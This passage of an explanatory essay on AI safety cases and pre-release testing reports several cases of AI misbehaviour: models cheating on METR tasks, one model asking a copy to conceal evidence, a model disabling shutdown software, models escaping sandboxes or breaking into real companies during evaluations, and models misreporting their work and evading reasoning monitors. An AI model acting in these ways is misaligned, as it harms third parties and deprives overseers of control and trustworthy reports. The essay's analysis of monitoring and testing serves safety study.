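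Ruling the danger out may be getting harder. In November 2026 OpenAI placed a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, at High for biology and chemistry. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the commentator thezvi doubts that the model belongs at Critical, the top of OpenAI's scale, but is "not so confident" of this, partly because it might be deliberately underperforming on the tests. The model is already at Critical for cyber capability. A model far above that threshold would be classified the same as one just over it, and the framework has no further level of safeguards to apply.

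### What a safety case contains

The stronger form does not depend on thresholds. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it does not pose an unacceptable risk. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the method comes from older safety-critical industries. Under this approach, a company with no threshold for manipulation would still have to argue that the risk of manipulation was acceptable.

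A safety case starts from a claim. The argument breaks the claim into smaller ones that together would make it true, and each of these rests on evidence. A project that began in November 2026 gives a good example. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, is assessing whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against the company, and whether the company would notice. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo will examine four claims:

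1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Strong tests and adversarial probing do not bring out subversion.
3. The models have not attempted subversion while employees were using them.
4. If a model did reason its way towards subversion, the reasoning would be detectable.

If all four claims are true, there is a decent argument that the models are not secretly working against OpenAI. The evidence includes training data for the first, test results for the second, records of flagged behaviour for the third and the monitoring systems themselves for the fourth. Apollo can also run its own tests.

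A reviewer then looks for counter-arguments by asking, for each claim, how the evidence could look just as good if the claim were false. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only in tests, which would undermine the second claim. This is a real concern because OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. The third claim depends on the fourth, because if the models can hide their reasoning, a clean record may mean only that nobody noticed the attempts. OpenAI also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra, in some tests, at evading monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

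The developer can respond with new evidence, a further safeguard or a more limited claim. For example, thezvi accepts that monitors can still catch particular attempts at sabotage when they see both a model's reasoning and its actions, so OpenAI could narrow the fourth claim to settings where its monitors see both and stop using the model elsewhere. If no response works, the case fails and the model does not advance.

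### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, applies this approach well before release. The company argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexities that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

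The guidelines cover three technical matters: training models to behave as intended, containing them, and monitoring them. They don't cover deployment, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out. Developers should check the training data and penalise models that try to exploit their test environments. They should also track whether a model recognises tests, and set levels of recognition that would block the run. Automated graders should not see a model's reasoning, since a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide the rest. To check containment, developers should have partly trained versions of the model attack the sandbox, and should keep tamper-proof records of what agents do.

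The rules about people are at least as important. Several senior managers, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and each of them should be able to veto the run, according to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The managers in charge of a run should answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges an urgent alert in time, the run should pause automatically. The guidelines also call for written dissents, in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and explain why, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

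Vetoes and dissents are useful because the people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead. But everyone with a veto works for OpenAI. thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, and would count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. He calls the guidelines a good list, but doubts that following all of them would make an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

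### Reviews at every stage

On 18 November OpenAI said it requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before release to outside users. During training, when the company is least sure how a model will behave, it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring, and it cuts the whole system off from the live internet. Later the model needs wider access to be useful, so the company relies more on the model's good behaviour and on controls in the surrounding software.

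OpenAI has also built the burden of proof into the software that runs its models. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* explains that any research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety justification. Before the model produces output, the software requests permission from a central service called Control Room. If the company stops the job, Control Room denies permission and the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, no model in frontier research can run until the service is working again.

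On 20 September, a model in training got around its network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run went on for about two and a half hours before it was stopped, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, as IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports. Control Room would make stopping a run much faster once somebody had decided to do it, but it can't be used to judge whether an approved safety justification was good.

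### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two respects. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it sometimes continued a task without asking for permission or used outside tools when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes her as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on these points.

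The faults resulted partly from an improvement. According to Mint, Jain said the model was less "lazy", meaning less inclined to give up when a task became difficult. A more persistent model is more useful, but it is also more likely to keep going when it should stop and ask.

Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's, University of London, thought OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout should not even be controversial. He told the Science Media Centre, a British press office for science, that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car knowing that its brakes sometimes fail. Fazl Barez of Oxford, quoted in the same collection (*expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*), welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed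 a problem may leave the problem in place.

The case is a limited example of the stronger form, because OpenAI had found the faults and was not withholding the model for lack of information. Baronchelli's comparison works because the carmaker also knows about the brakes. The case shows that OpenAI will hold back a model that fails its tests, which is less demanding than holding one back because nobody has a good test. OpenAI also gave up relatively little, since GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and the company hoped to train later models from the same base.

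OpenAI also hasn't said what standard a model must meet. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, it disclosed that the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work, though it said the two performed similarly on most alignment tests. The fault sounds similar to one of those that had stopped GPT-6.1, but it may have been much milder. Without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard applied to GPT-6.1 or OpenAI changed the standard.

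### MIRI's objection: the frameworks imply too much confidence

In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer examine five company frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for arguing that advanced AI is likely to end in disaster, published the essay, but it speaks only for its three authors. They compare frontier development to crossing a minefield. They argue that the frameworks make some attempt to avoid the mines that companies can detect, do less to improve detection, and do almost nothing about the mines that nobody can detect yet.

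On this view, a developer should estimate the total risk of what it is doing and stop if the risk exceeds the benefit. That means estimating how likely it is that the developer has overlooked a dangerous ability, has missed one in testing, or lacks an adequate safeguard. None of the five frameworks has a process for estimating these probabilities.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that Heron has some dangerous ability. If it does, there is a 10% chance that the company never thought of that ability. If the company did think of it, there is a 20% chance that the tests missed it, and if the tests found it, there is a 30% chance that the safeguards fail. A company that considers only safeguard failure would put the remaining risk at 20% × 30%, or 6%. If it counts every step, the chance that a dangerous ability gets through is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.30,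 or about 50%, so the remaining risk is 20% × 50%, or about 10%.

Collman and colleagues also found an apparent contradiction in Anthropic's framework. The company promised to make a compelling case that it was not overlooking any threat that posed substantial risk, but it left highly persuasive AI out of its commitments because it did not understand the danger well enough. Even if that danger is small, a company that doesn't understand it well can't claim to have shown this.

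The three authors accept the objection that such probabilities would be guesses, and say that a company should write its guesses down and revise them, as NASA does with its estimates of catastrophic failure. The Heron example gives them some support, because the least certain number affects the result fairly little. If the chance of never having thought of the ability is 1% instead of 10%, the remaining risk is about 9%, and if it is 40%, about 13%. But the initial 20% matters much more, because doubling it doubles the result, and an assessor may have no better basis for that figure than for the other.

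Another reply is that company practice has changed since early 2025. Treating a threshold as crossed makes some allowance for tests that miss a dangerous ability, and OpenAI's September guidelines call for an account of residual risk. Neither change deals with abilities that nobody thought of. thezvi similarly worries that the new guidelines still work by listing risks.

The deepest disagreement is about what follows if nobody can put a limit on the total risk. The essay points out that most engineering failures have bounded results, since even the worst bridge collapse will not kill a billion people. Its authors think AI has no such bound, and that the most likely result of creating superintelligence with today's understanding is disaster. On that view, a rule that no frontier developer could satisfy is working correctly. Someone who thinks the worst plausible outcome is a serious but limited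 cyberattack will see the same rule as effectively a ban. More careful documentation won't settle this, because the two sides disagree about how bad the outcome could be.

### The risks that a safety case leaves out

Ziosi and colleagues' warning that a safety case cannot rule out unknown risks is correct but incomplete. Heron's makers could have written an excellent safety case on cyberattacks, biology and manipulation that withstood every counter-argument, and the towns could still have lost their water.

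*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar experience on a smaller scale. OpenAI gave some employees a model that could work on long tasks, and it failed in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. The company withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored access to a limited group. No safety case written beforehand would have mentioned those failures. But because only a limited group was using the model, OpenAI could learn about them with tolerable harm. This is a good argument for reviewing a model at each stage.

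Outsiders may also notice things that employees miss. OpenAI has given Apollo and three other organisations access to some of its internal systems, and hopes that they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. Apollo will publish its conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the arrangement but considers it weaker than what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, which was to give evaluators the same access as employees.

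Because a safety case applies only to a stated context, it can help even when nobody has thought of the danger. Suppose Heron's safety case covered office work and programming. Planning maintenance for water pumps would then be outside it, and the company would have to block that use or extend the case before allowing it. Nobody would need to foresee identical schedules, only to notice that the model was being used for something the case did not cover. But customers buy a general-purpose model because they can use it for almost anything, and a safety case whose stated context is "general use" would not provide this protection.

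### The price of caution

Requiring the developer to rule out danger takes money and time, even when the model turns out to be harmless. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors, and says that the stronger security came at great cost and delayed its research. The safeguards may also affect customers. OpenAI vice president Amelia Glaese said Astra's safeguards may "sometimes slow, pause, or stop legitimate work", according to Claims Journal.

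When real attacks are rare, most of the requests a safeguard blocks are harmless. Suppose Heron receives 10 million questions about biology in a month, and 100 of them come from people who want to make a weapon. A classifier that catches 95% of the dangerous questions and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the others would stop 95 dangerous questions and about 50,000 harmless ones, so more than 500 students, doctors and researchers would be refused for each dangerous question stopped. Those refusals might be justified if they prevent a pandemic, but not if Heron's answers wouldn't have helped the 95 people anyway, and the company doesn't know whether they would have.

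Developers can reduce this drawback without giving up the precaution. Anthropic lets vetted organisations apply for exemptions from some of its classifiers, and still monitors their use of the model. It also reports that the released version of its classifiers wrongly blocks considerably fewer requests than the research version did. But exemptions favour established institutions, and a student working alone may have no way to qualify.

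The harm from delay is harder to reduce. A model that finds security flaws is useful to the people who repair them, so every month of waiting leaves some flaws open that defenders could have closed. A company also loses more by waiting if its rivals don't wait. After GPT-6.1 Astra was shelved, thezvi suggested that Anthropic could hold back its own next large model because it was ahead, at least until a competitor caught up. A company that was behind would lose more by doing the same.

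The length of the delay depends on what is missing. Heron's makers could finish the cyber test in three weeks and the biology trial in a year. No valid test for manipulation exists, so a rule that required one would hold the model back until somebody invented it. Supporters of the stronger form can avoid that delay by accepting other kinds of argument. The company might release Heron to 500 vetted businesses, bar it from political topics, and argue that under those limits the model could have little effect on public opinion, however persuasive it was. The company would then have a safety case for the small release, and would need a new one for each expansion.

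## Disagreement over whether a model's worst case can be measured

The largest possible oil spill in Galveston Bay was easy to state because a tanker can't spill more oil than it carries. Nobody has an equivalent figure for a frontier model. Testers have to estimate the limit of its abilities from its performance, and a worst-case analysis or safety case can be no more reliable than that estimate. Some developers try to get close to the limit by acting as attackers before release. Whether this works matters most when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, since it can't take them back.

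### Why a capability test gives a lower bound

A model that completes a task without cheating can do at least that much, but a model that fails might still succeed with stronger elicitation. Testing can therefore establish a minimum for a model's ability but not a maximum. Suppose Heron's testers try three set-ups, and the model completes 25%, 32% and 40% of a set of cyberattack tasks. It can complete at least 40% of them, and a fourth set-up could raise that minimum but not lower it.

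Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase an attacker's chance of success. If Heron finds a working attack in 1% of attempts, a test with one attempt per task will nearly always record a failure. An attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) if the attempts are independent.

Developers try to move from this floor towards an upper estimate by making elicitation as strong as they can, with extra training, better tools and many attempts. They aim to test a version of the model at least as capable as any that a real attacker could build from it. They also test without safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous question scores zero even if it could have answered. They then add a safety margin to the measured score to allow for whatever they have missed.

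Testing steps that any serious attack would need also helps. If a model can't manage one of them even with strong elicitation, it probably can't carry out the whole attack. But this works only if nobody else can supply the missing step. A model that is bad at laboratory work could still be dangerous when used by someone with laboratory skills.

A score can be too high as well as too low. The model may have been trained on the answers or exploited a flaw in the grading software, and then the score isn't even a reliable lower bound on its ability.

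### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure a worst case in 2025, before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download). Developers of earlier open-weight models had typically reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about what an attacker could do after changing the model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead asked how capable gpt-oss could become if somebody deliberately trained it to do harm, and whether it would then be more capable than existing models.

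The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could train gpt-oss much further but could not build such a model from scratch. They played this attacker themselves, using OpenAI's most effective training methods, and produced two versions without working safeguards, one specialised in biology and the other in cybersecurity. They left out self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI's policy tracked, because they thought gpt-oss was not close to the High threshold and that such training was unlikely to get it there.

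They compared these versions with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged below High in both fields, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused to answer and partly because it had become more capable. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On outside tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

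The cyber version hardly improved. Its tests included capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden information, and longer exercises on simulated networks. It never did better than o3, and no model completed any of the network exercises without hints. Most of its failures had little to do with cybersecurity, such as managing its time badly or abandoning promising approaches too soon. The researchers tried several other ways to improve the model's scores, but none added more than four percentage points.

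They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. A well-funded attacker could afford that many when searching published code for flaws, but making that many on a live system would risk detection.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capabilities already available, without significantly advancing the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

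The comparison with other open-weight models is fairly convincing. The researchers did not give those models the same extra training, so the models' true worst cases were probably worse than their scores indicate, and gpt-oss probably added less danger than the figures suggest. The comparison with o3 is weaker. It shows that gpt-oss is below High only if o3 is too, and OpenAI's tests of o3 have the same limitation as any other capability tests.

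The researchers accept that they may not have reached the model's maximum capability. Their training material was fairly small, and for cybersecurity it included no previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple tools, although other studies had got better results from systems that divide a task among several agents. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biological material in the model's original training data, so the researchers checked whether an attacker could gain by putting it back. o4-mini, which was trained without that reduction, did about equally well on the biology tests, which suggests that an attacker would get little quick benefit from doing so.

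A larger budget would have helped with most of these limits, but the study could still only have estimated what an attacker could do with the methods of 2025. The weights will still be available when attackers have better methods.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI's approach relied on a moving target and internal frameworks, without outside oversight. SecureBio took part in the testing, but OpenAI alone made the decision. The moving target seems the more serious problem. Suppose each new open-weight model scores three points higher on a biology test than the best one before it. Each developer could truthfully claim that its release adds little, but after ten releases attackers would have a model that scores 30 points higher. Wallace and colleagues give a similar warning and recommend that developers consider the absolute risk of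 a release as well as the risk it adds.

### DeepSeek's three levels

According to Özcan and colleagues, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba released open-weight models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss, without presenting comparable evaluations. When DeepSeek released another, V3.2, in December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the model's documentation mentioned no pre-release safety tests. DeepSeek may have run some privately, but outsiders had no way to know.

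A year later DeepSeek published a summary of its policy on systemic risks. As IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* describes it, the policy sorts models into three levels by comparing them with other companies' models:

- **L1** is for models that are less capable than the strongest existing open-weight model. DeepSeek may offer them as a service and publish their weights.
- **L2** is for models that match or exceed the strongest open-weight model but are below the global frontier. Before release, DeepSeek must analyse the model against its red lines (the limits it sets on risk), apply strict safeguards and obtain explicit approval. Before publishing the weights, it must also test the model without guardrails and consider a staged release.
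- **L3** is for models at or beyond the global frontier. These also need the red-line analysis, and DeepSeek may not publish their weights unless it can show a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and records this internally.

The rule for L3 puts the burden of proof on the developer, and L2 models must be tested without guardrails, which is part of what OpenAI did with gpt-oss. However, DeepSeek assigns the levels by comparing its models with those of rivals, so the levels have the moving-target problem. Once somebody else publishes a dangerous open-weight model, a slightly weaker one from DeepSeek counts as L1. DeepSeek also has to place each model using benchmark scores, which are lower bounds on capability, so a model could end up a level too low if testers did not try hard to bring out its full abilities.

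IT之家 gives no figure for a sufficient margin, and outsiders can't check a margin that the company records only internally. A developer could measure how much extra training adds to a model's capabilities, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, and choose the margin from that. The extra training added a lot in biology and almost nothing in cybersecurity, so a margin that suited one field would have been wrong for the other.

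### How much a clean result rules out

A developer may also need to know how often a model does something harmful during ordinary use. The evidence is usually a series of tests without a failure, and a simple calculation gives the failure rates that such a series rules out.

Suppose Heron's makers run 300 tests in which the model could delete files that it has been told to keep, and it never does. If it deletes files with probability *p* on each run, the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean series would have had only a 5% chance:

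(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is about 3/*n*, or 1% with 300 clean runs.

A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 deletions in a million uses. To lower the bound to one deletion per million uses, the company would need three million runs without a deletion. The true rate may be much lower than the bound, or zero, but 300 tests can't show that.

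The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. If the 300 runs are 30 scenarios run ten times each, and the model always does the same thing in the same scenario, the company has only 30 independent results and the bound is about 10%. The formula further assumes that the graders notice every failure, and the bound doubles if they catch only half.

Real use also has to resemble the tests for their results to apply. Attackers look for requests that work and then repeat them, so a low failure rate on typical requests offers little protection against them.

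Some models appear to recognise tests, which can undermine the calculation. Suppose Heron recognises 90% of its tests and always behaves well when it does. Only 30 of the 300 runs then provide evidence about how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real, and the upper bound on its deletion rate in those situations is about 10%, or 100,000 deletions in a million uses. If a model recognises a share *r* of the tests, the bound is 3/[*n*(1 − *r*)]. If it recognises all of them, the tests provide no upper bound, however many the company runs.

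Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026 and cautioned that the model often seemed to detect that it was being evaluated, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. The group also found that, after a warning that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests, but in only 2% when the instructions explicitly told it to allow shutdown. So even if a model never detected tests, a developer couldn't use one failure rate to estimate the number of failures in a million uses without knowing what instructions users will give.

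The formula also applies only to harms that graders can recognise in a single run. Each of Heron's maintenance schedules could have been sensible for the utility that asked for it, and the harm came only from the schedules being similar. The makers could therefore have checked a million of them, one at a time, without finding a failure.

### Three answers about GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 to measure its time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this by giving a model over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. METR had plenty of results for Sol but could not agree on a single interpretation of them.

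METR detected more cheating from GPT-5.6 Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same software. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
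|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can measure reliably |

The middle interval is wide, from less than two working days to more than five working years, because discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

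The standard method gives no credit to a model that cheats on a task it could have solved properly, so its figure of 11.3 hours may be too low. Counting cheating as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Finding a hidden answer takes some skill, and an assessor worried about cyberattacks might well care about it, but the task was supposed to measure a different skill. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

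METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, both of which suggested that the model was not far ahead of the state of the art. This is a reasonable way to judge what is likely, but it is less suited to a worst-case analysis, because no one can tell in advance from a trend which model will depart from it.

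Because the model's misbehaviour was fairly open, and OpenAI found it and told METR about it, METR thought OpenAI would probably also catch something worse, such as a model systematically seeking power. METR might be more worried if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because the model could have learned to hide it. In one incident OpenAI reported, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. METR thinks evaluators can't use ordinary pre-release tests to settle whether a model is hiding misbehaviour, and need deep access to a company's internal systems.

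METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR changed none of its conclusions as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any that relied on private information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### When the test causes the harm

Tests can also cause harm. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity test runs for cases in which a model had reached the internet. It found three incidents, involving six runs, in which models had broken into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models were doing capture-the-flag exercises built by a partner, Irregular. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet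 access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and took passwords and other credentials. It also got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real and carried on.

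Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry for programmers. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from it to get further into that company's systems. Early on, the model had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers correctly gave the year as 2026.

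An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped once it identified the target as real. The earliest incidents dated from April, and neither of the two victims Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500. If every run had carried that risk, a sample of 300 would have had about a 99% chance of containing no incident, and Anthropic would have needed roughly 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing one. But the risk was not spread evenly, since four of the six runs came from the same exercise. Checking that exercise's internet connection once would have been far more useful than thousands more runs.

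The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect released versions, because Anthropic wanted to measure their underlying capabilities. The company says the safeguards on its released models would have blocked this behaviour. The models still had their safety training, but it was not enough to prevent the break-ins.

In these incidents, models mistook the real world for a test and behaved worse as a result, which is the opposite of the problem with models that recognise tests. Developers that get better at convincing a model that its surroundings are real might see more honest behaviour. Telling the model that nothing is real may reveal more of what it can do, but this assurance is true only in a sealed environment.

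Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* also attributes them to two alignment problems, including motivated reasoning. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, though SecurityWeek reports that the company is still most concerned about the one involving Mythos 5. It has commissioned METR to investigate, with access to Anthropic's staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

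Fixing the internet connection would not remove all of the risk. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic notes that the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

### What this means for a rule to test first

The 1978 rule let an agency consider more than money when deciding whether essential information cost too much to obtain. A developer could likewise count the harm a test might do. Suppose a cyber test would prevent $20 million of expected damage by showing Heron's makers which safeguards the model needs, but an escape during the test would cause $100 million of damage. If the chance of an escape is one in 1,000, the expected harm is $100,000 and the test is well worth running. If the chance is above one in five,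 the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit.

A company may underestimate this burden because much of it falls on other people. The owners of the 15 systems, for example, had not agreed to take part in Anthropic's test. A rule based only on whether a developer can bear the burden of a test would not account for the burden on these owners.

The rule could require developers to secure the test environment first, but they can't easily know how much security is needed until they have tested what the model can do. It is safer to assume that the model is dangerous when designing the environment, as a developer does when it treats a threshold as crossed. Testers can also start with written questions, move on to isolated exercises, and give the model access to anything real only if the earlier results justify it. This slows testing, and the isolated exercises may miss abilities that appear only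 in realistic conditions. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks.

The case for testing without safeguards is strongest for open-weight models. Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards removed have appeared since its release, so OpenAI had tested something close to what members of the public would soon be running. The unprotected version of a closed model may never leave the company unless it gets out through testing, though thieves could steal the weights or users could get around the safeguards.

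Some dangerous tests are also unnecessary. If Heron's makers have already decided to apply their strongest safeguards, they don't need another test that could only confirm that those safeguards are necessary. They would still need a test that could show whether the safeguards were too weak, and that may be the riskiest one to run.

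## Disagreement over whether unknown risks can be found before release

Developers can only test for harms that somebody has named. The company that made Heron could count deleted files because someone had thought that the model might delete them. Nobody had thought of the pumps, so the company would have learned nothing about the water supply even if it had run the deletion test three million times.

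When the grader doesn't check for a harm, the test has no chance of catching it, however many times evaluators run it. The earlier formula for interpreting a clean result then gives the same probability of danger as before the test.

Someone who reads the transcripts of the same runs, or watches what the model does to the computers around it, may still notice something odd that has no effect on the score. Most ways of searching for unknown risks depend on somebody looking at a model without a fixed question in mind.

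People disagree about how much a search for unknown risks can achieve before release. European rules require some open-ended testing, which makes sense only if it can find something. But Shevlane and others (2023), quoted in *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), thought it impossible to anticipate fully how a model will interact with a complex environment, partly because users might find new applications for it. This surely rules out a complete search, but an incomplete one could still be worth the effort.

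### Red teams and outside testers

Open-ended red teaming is adversarial testing that looks for harms not on any prior list. The developer gives skilled testers access to the model, plenty of time and few instructions, and asks them to report whatever worries them. Testers can find a harm that appears within a few hours of one person's use and looks wrong to that person. For example, a tester might discover that Heron invents safety certificates for machinery when a customer seems to be in a hurry.

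A tester who posed as a water utility would have received a sensible maintenance schedule. To find the problem, the tester would have had to pose as dozens of utilities and compare the answers, and few people would do that unless they already suspected one. Red teams also tend to miss harms that take months to develop, such as a loss of skill among engineers who no longer plan maintenance themselves.

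Outside testers help most when their expertise differs from the developer's. A security specialist who saw Heron's schedule might check whether it revealed anything useful to a saboteur. A water engineer would be more likely to ask what the neighbouring utilities were doing that week. But a developer can't recruit from every profession, and choosing among them requires some idea of how people will use the model. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature, partly because a frontier model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and what tools they connect to it. They also say that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

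Comparing the findings of two independent teams can also give a rough estimate of how many problems both have missed, a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 24 problems with Heron and another finds 20, with 12 problems on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's problems, so it may have found about half of all the problems, which would put the total at about 40. Together the teams found 32, so about eight would remain.

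This estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. Two teams of security specialists would look in the same places and find many of the same problems, which would make the estimate too low. A problem that neither team could recognise, such as the pump failure, does not affect the estimate.

### Learning from a small release

A staged release lets a company observe how people use a model instead of guessing. Suppose an unforeseen failure happens once in every 20,000 uses. If 500 customers each use Heron 40 times a day, the company should expect about one failure a day, and the chance of a week without one is about 0.1%. A red team that tries the model 2,000 times has only about a 10% chance of seeing the failure.

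The company learns this way only by letting some harm happen, so the method suits harms that are small when few people use the model, but not those that could be catastrophic the first time, such as help with a pathogen.

Some harms also don't appear until many people are using the model. Suppose neighbouring utilities can cover for one another as long as no more than 30% of them have pumps out of service in the same week. If 10 of a region's 200 utilities use Heron, identical schedules affect only 5% of them and nobody loses water. The company might take this as evidence of safety and open the model to all 200. If it instead doubled the number of utilities at each stage, the first shortage would come at 80 utilities, or 40%, and affect a few towns. Smaller steps tend to make the first failure smaller, though the company may still not see it coming.

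### Invented disasters and estimated losses

Carpenter and colleagues propose searching for unknown risks by inventing detailed disaster scenarios and estimating the losses from each. They want to counter what they call the Lucretius problem, the tendency to infer future risks only from past experience. They divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Writing scenarios moves events from the third group to the second.

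The idea comes from terrorism insurance in the United States, where insurers must estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario from 2024, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The scenario gives the street corner, the size of the bomb, the wind direction and the area affected. Insurers have to estimate property damage, the cost of interrupted business and injured workers' medical costs. The detail makes an estimate possible because an insurer can look up which buildings and workers it covers in that area.

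For AI, one team would write scenarios like this, and a separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how likely each one is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers would receive a summary, and the teams would repeat the process regularly. Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to work independently, because a writer who also estimated the likelihoods might be tempted to exaggerate them for a favourite scenario.

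The simplest version of their mathematics is a standard insurance model called a compound Poisson process. The total loss by time *t* is

*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ

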